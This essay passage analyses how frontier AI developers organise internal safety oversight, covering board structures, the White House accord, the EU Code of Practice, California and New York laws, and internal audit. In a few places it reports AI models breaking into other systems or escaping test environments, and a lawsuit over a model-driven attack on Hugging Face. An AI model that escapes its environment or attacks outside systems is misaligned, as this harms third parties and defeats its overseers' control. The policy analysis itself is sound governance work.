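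It is also unclear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, top leadership can reject the internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Peters reported in 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, that the committee could itself delay a launch. According to these two documents, a release could therefore stop at any of three points. Nobody has published an account of which one stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether Altman simply agreed with the researchers.

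In 2025 OpenAI said that the leaders of the advisory group served one-year terms, to balance experience with fresh views. Rotation could guard against the normalization of deviance, but a leader who expects to return to an ordinary job may be reluctant to annoy her future boss. Hoos and colleagues' training-ground experiment also suggests this risk.

OpenAI has since tried to require safety checks before work on a model continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. A required review could matter more than Glaese's place on the organization chart, because someone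 would have to approve each step even if no tester objected. The effect will depend on who gives the approval and whether they have a launch date to meet.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has no parent company, and it tried to protect itself from its investors through its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group whose members are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The trustees' job is to consider the public benefit as well as profit. By contrast, shareholders elect a conglomerate's board, which also has to oversee advertising, retail or rockets.

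The trust influences decisions indirectly, through the directors it elects. It doesn't review models, and those directors would have to learn of a danger from Anthropic's management or staff before the board could act. The board could then dismiss the chief executive, though OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests the dismissal might not last. Anthropic said that year that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' independence may depend partly on not provoking investors too much.

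In February 2026, Anthropic revised its main safety policy and dropped a promise to hold back training if it could not make a model safe enough, even if competitors continued. It argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. That may be a good argument, and the trust may have agreed with it, but the change shows that competition can lead a company to drop a safety promise even when shareholder representatives aren't a majority of its board.

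The break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests had a somewhat different cause from those by OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, so they did not technically escape. Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, according to 凤凰网.

Such incidents occurred at two developers with a conglomerate parent or owner and at two without. Four developers are far too few to compare rates, and the companies differ in how many tests they run and how hard they look for incidents afterwards. But the incidents do show that frontier developers can be careless even when no large company owns them.

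### What a parent adds and takes away

The best argument for placing an AI team inside a large company is probably the company's other income. If a delay cost $500 million in lost sales, an independent laboratory with yearly revenue of $20 billion would lose 2.5% of its revenue, while a conglomerate with $400 billion would lose about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. The conglomerate can afford to wait, whereas the laboratory may need the new model to persuade investors to fund the next one.

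Money from a company's other businesses helps only if the person making the decision benefits from it. A head of the AI unit who will lose his job over a missed deadline will not care much that advertising had a good quarter. The chief executive may also have promised investors that the AI spending will pay off, something Meta's finance chief seems well aware of. In that case, the other businesses fund safety work but do not make anyone more willing to wait.

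A large parent also has lawyers, internal auditors and security engineers. AsiaOne's account of OpenAI's code suggests that a company can become very important before it has adequate security. An older conglomerate has usually had more time to build its security, but the Chinese theft of Microsoft's signing key shows that size and experience don't guarantee protection. The parent's staff also have to get involved early, and GM's apparently didn't at Cruise.

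The drawbacks of placing an AI team inside a large company are sales targets in other divisions and a board with little time for AI. A model may have to be ready for a phone launch, a cloud contract and an advertising product, and a delay will hurt the manager of each. An independent laboratory has fewer such managers, but it still has its own customers and investors. OpenAI's executives cited a release date though no other division had asked for one.

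OpenAI and Anthropic are not completely independent either. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power. An investor that can threaten to withhold computing power may influence a laboratory without owning it. Conversely, Musk ran xAI much as he pleased both before and after SpaceX bought it, so the purchase may have made little difference to who actually controlled it.

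The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded AI developers on safety in December 2025. The grades varied as much among developers outside conglomerates as between them and developers inside conglomerates. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent company, got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, which did not yet belong to SpaceX, and the independent Chinese developer DeepSeek each got a D.

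These ratings also depend a lot on what companies publish. A lab that wants to attract safety researchers has a reason to write long policies and detailed reports, while a conglomerate's lawyers may prefer to say less. OpenAI received its C+ a few months before its executives told two employees that the tests could not wait. Raters could not have read those emails, and a company with worse published documents might have responded better to such a warning.

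## What pledges and laws require of internal safety teams

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The companies promised four kinds of checks on their frontier models. The accord is voluntary, but laws in Europe and the United States also affect how AI companies organize their safety work.

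The six companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure its models do not break into other systems.
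- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) cites news reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. His role may help explain why the accord leaves so much to the companies.

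The accord originally had no deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on some in December with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the audit itself, so a company could hire its auditor on time and wait a year for the first findings.

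### What the accord leaves to the companies

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers in detail but doesn't cover who manages the internal team, who pays for it or whether it can stop a release.

The board committee has to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal testing team. The team can therefore report to the board, but its boss may still be in the product unit. Google could apparently meet this commitment with testers in DeepMind, in global affairs or in both. In Norman and colleagues' experiment, internal auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to a board committee, so reporting to the board may not make testers more candid.

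The committee is supposed to be independent, but that may mean little at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

Companies also have to "empower" the internal team to make sure problems get fixed, which could mean anything from giving it a veto to letting it send reminders. The companies don't promise to fix problems before a launch. In the invented case of the email assistant, the launch manager could put off fixing the fault until the first update and still claim to be following the accord.

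The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, since the accord only calls for them to "partner with" one. The factories in Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment there changed it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive consumers. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

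Still, the deadlines make parts of the accord easier to check than most safety promises. In January 2027 a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor and the members of its board committee. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor or the committee has changed a decision.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include a model helping someone make biological weapons and people losing control of a model. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

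Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta did accept the White House accord, which Microsoft and Amazon rejected.

The Code is more detailed than the accord about who should do what. Companies can meet its rules on responsibility in a standard way that closely resembles the three lines model. A board committee or similar independent body oversees systemic risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole process works.

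This part of the Code comes closer than anything else in these documents to a rule about reporting lines. OpenAI's structure since July 2026 seems hard to fit into it, because the head of its safety teams is also a vice president of research and reports to the chief research officer. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring job to a different executive, or by showing that another structure works equally well. Google's decision to put some testers in global affairs fits the standard arrangement better, although the Code does not require every tester to work outside the unit that builds the models.

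The Code also requires a company's leaders to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI's Superalignment team did receive far less computing power than the company had promised, a rule like this might have helped the team's leaders complain. But the company decides how much is enough, and a product division could still control the budget.

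Under the Code's rules on risk culture, companies should let staff challenge decisions and should avoid rewarding them for taking excessive risks. The people who assess risks should be independent enough to be unbiased. Under the Code, one suggested sign of a healthy culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company can learn from a survey that staff are uncomfortable doing so and still fail to fix the problem, as Boeing did after its 2016 survey.

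A company that follows the Code should not release a model if it judges the systemic risks unacceptable. But the Code does not give the chief risk officer or the testers a veto, so the executives who want the release may also make that judgment.

The Act's requirements for these models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A conglomerate with annual revenue of $400 billion could be fined up to $12 billion, enough to get the attention of people far above the AI unit. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, which says much less than the Code about how to organize a safety team.

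### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward this threshold, so a small AI unit cannot avoid the rules if its parent company's revenue exceeds it.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it, but the law doesn't prescribe those practices. A company could state that its testers report to the launch manager, and this would not in itself break the law.

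The state can, however, fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. If Google's framework included the internal team it promised under the White House accord, the state could enforce that part of the voluntary promise. The fines also give companies a reason to promise little or use vague language. Companies can revise their frameworks too, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a major change.

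A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a large company's decision about a launch, because a conglomerate with annual revenue of $400 billion takes in that much in about 80 seconds. Bad publicity might worry its executives more.

SB 53 may do more for safety staff by protecting whistleblowers. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A tester can get a warning to the board without her manager's approval, whether she works in an embedded team or a separate one. Anonymity could also reduce the personal threat that the auditors in Norman and colleagues' study saw in taking bad news to a board committee, although the manager of a small team may still guess who wrote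 a report.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The email assistant's fault would probably fall outside the definition, even though it could expose many customers' private files.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also lets each company decide whom its safety team reports to.

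| | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the safety team reports to | A board committee gets its reports; its manager is not specified | In the standard arrangement, risk monitoring belongs to an executive who does not run research or products | The company decides |
| Who funds the team | Not specified | The company's leaders must ensure enough resources; the budget owner is not specified | Not specified |
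| Whether the team can stop a release | Not specified | The team has no veto, but the company should not release a model with unacceptable risks | Not specified |
| Who chooses outside auditors or evaluators | Apparently the company | The company | No outside audit required |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | California's is in force; New York's starts on January 1, 2027 |

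Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete because the technology has changed so fast.

Lawsuits could put pressure on companies even without new rules about internal teams. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If they win, AI companies can expect to pay for more of the harm their models do to outsiders, which could change the decision in the release example even if the safety team kept the same place in the company.

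### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Many AI companies published safety frameworks before these laws required them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

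The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best practice then in use on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on board risk committees and internal audit. A zero may mean only that the company's AI safety framework gives these groups no role, even if the company has them. Large listed companies have board audit committees, and most big technology companies have internal auditors, as Schuett observed. Leaving them out of the framework is still a problem, because an auditor who reviews only invoices and tax will not notice a badly designed dangerous-capability test.

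The scores are based on documents, so they can make a company look better or worse than it is. A company that describes a powerful risk committee will score well even if the committee meets once a year and approves everything. But if a chief executive always listens to the head of safety and nobody writes this down, the company gets no credit for it.

Several companies have changed their rules since the review. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training, which would probably lower its score on when to stop. It also introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. OpenAI described new required reviews in November. Neither company's changes clearly give internal auditors a larger role.

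The White House accord could raise the scores for board committees and internal checks if companies add the new arrangements to their frameworks. Five of the six signatories build frontier models as a main activity, so the number of zero scores could fall considerably within a few months. Nobody seems to have rescored the revised frameworks yet.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

In a 2022 paper, Schuett gave three reasons for AI companies to adopt the three lines model. Writing down who is responsible for each risk could reveal risks that nobody is managing. Having one group challenge another could expose weak practices. The board could oversee management better if it had a source of information that management did not control.

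He developed the third reason in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first released in 2023. Frontier models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, and even experts find it hard to estimate the risk. A board that hears only from management may therefore badly misjudge the danger. Internal auditors could examine how the company reached its estimate and tell the board directly what they found. They could also take reports from whistleblowers.

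Suppose a safety team reports that a model failed to help with any step of making a virus. An internal auditor can check that claim without knowing more biology than the team. She can ask whether the testers used the version without safeguards, how long they tried, and whether anyone left out runs that went badly. She could also have some of the tests repeated, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and bring in an outside specialist for questions she cannot answer.

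Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors may not be good enough to spot bad practices. He still considers internal audit an obvious first step, because AI companies can borrow it from other industries. The argument would be stronger with better evidence that internal audit reduces risk in those industries, which he did not find.

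A company could also set up a panel of experts to advise its board. Many directors work part-time and sit on several boards, so they may know little about AI. Schuett suggests in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that such a panel should advise and monitor the directors. The company has to decide the panel's responsibilities, legal form, members and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company.

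Existing panels differ widely in their authority. Schuett notes that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's Aether committee only advises the company's leaders. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google abandoned an outside advisory council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when employees objected to one of the members. None of these examples shows that a panel would stop a valuable frontier model, which would cost a company far more than removing a post.

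### Duplicated work and checks on paper

Overlapping safety checks can waste a lot of engineers' time. An internal team, an internal auditor, an outside auditor and a European evaluator might each ask the same engineer for the same test results. If each request takes two days, she loses eight days and may start giving every group the same hasty answer. The company can have the groups share results, but then they can all reach the wrong conclusion from one badly designed test.

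Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 0.8%. But if each relied on the others and caught only 40%, together they would miss 21.6%, slightly more than the one careful reviewer. These numbers are invented, and the effect is probably smaller in most companies, but GM's committees show that a fault can pass through several groups without any of them taking responsibility.

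One remedy is to have each group answer a different question. The safety team could judge whether the model is dangerous, the internal auditor could check whether the team ran the tests it described, and the outside auditor could check whether the company acted on the results. A named executive would still have to decide whether to release the model.

Checks that exist only on paper, like some of Boeing's new reporting lines, are harder to prevent. The White House deadlines could lead to more of them, because a company can form a team and hold a committee meeting by January without giving the team or the committee any influence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suspected that some banks had done much the same under the Dodd-Frank Act.

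The requirements can still help. A new committee with little influence may gain some later, especially if it saw a warning that management ignored before an accident. Directors who have received a written report also find it harder to claim that nobody told them.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that assesses other companies' security and AI controls. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise even if one had a thorough audit and the other a superficial one.

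Desai gives the example of an audit firm that accepts a narrow assignment, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. Customers may take this as approval of the whole system, although the audit left out the worst risks. If the same firm helped design the controls, it would also be judging its own work. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews, and she thinks accreditation would help in some cases.

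Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain customers from the standards Desai recommends. Her criticism of the accord is still sound, and anyone can check it against the text. Her commercial interest matters more when judging the remedy she proposes. Accreditation might exclude small groups of researchers who are very good at finding dangerous abilities but have no experience of formal audits. Desai recognizes that audits need both kinds of expertise and that costs could be a problem for smaller developers.

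Professional standards also don't remove an auditor's main reason to go easy on a client, which is the hope of another contract next year. Recertifying auditors did not solve this problem in Gujarat. In *Independence and Safety*, an essay about robotaxis, Koopman argues that nobody can be expected to work routinely against their own interests, however good their intentions.

US law partly addresses this problem for financial audits by making a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the outside auditor. AI companies could give their new board committees the same job. That would keep the head of the AI unit from choosing a lenient auditor but would help little if the directors also wanted a quick launch.

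The White House task force could go further by collecting fees from all six companies and assigning auditors by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would need enough qualified auditors, and there may be very few who understand frontier models and do not already work for one of the six. The task force could start more modestly by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the first one's tests.
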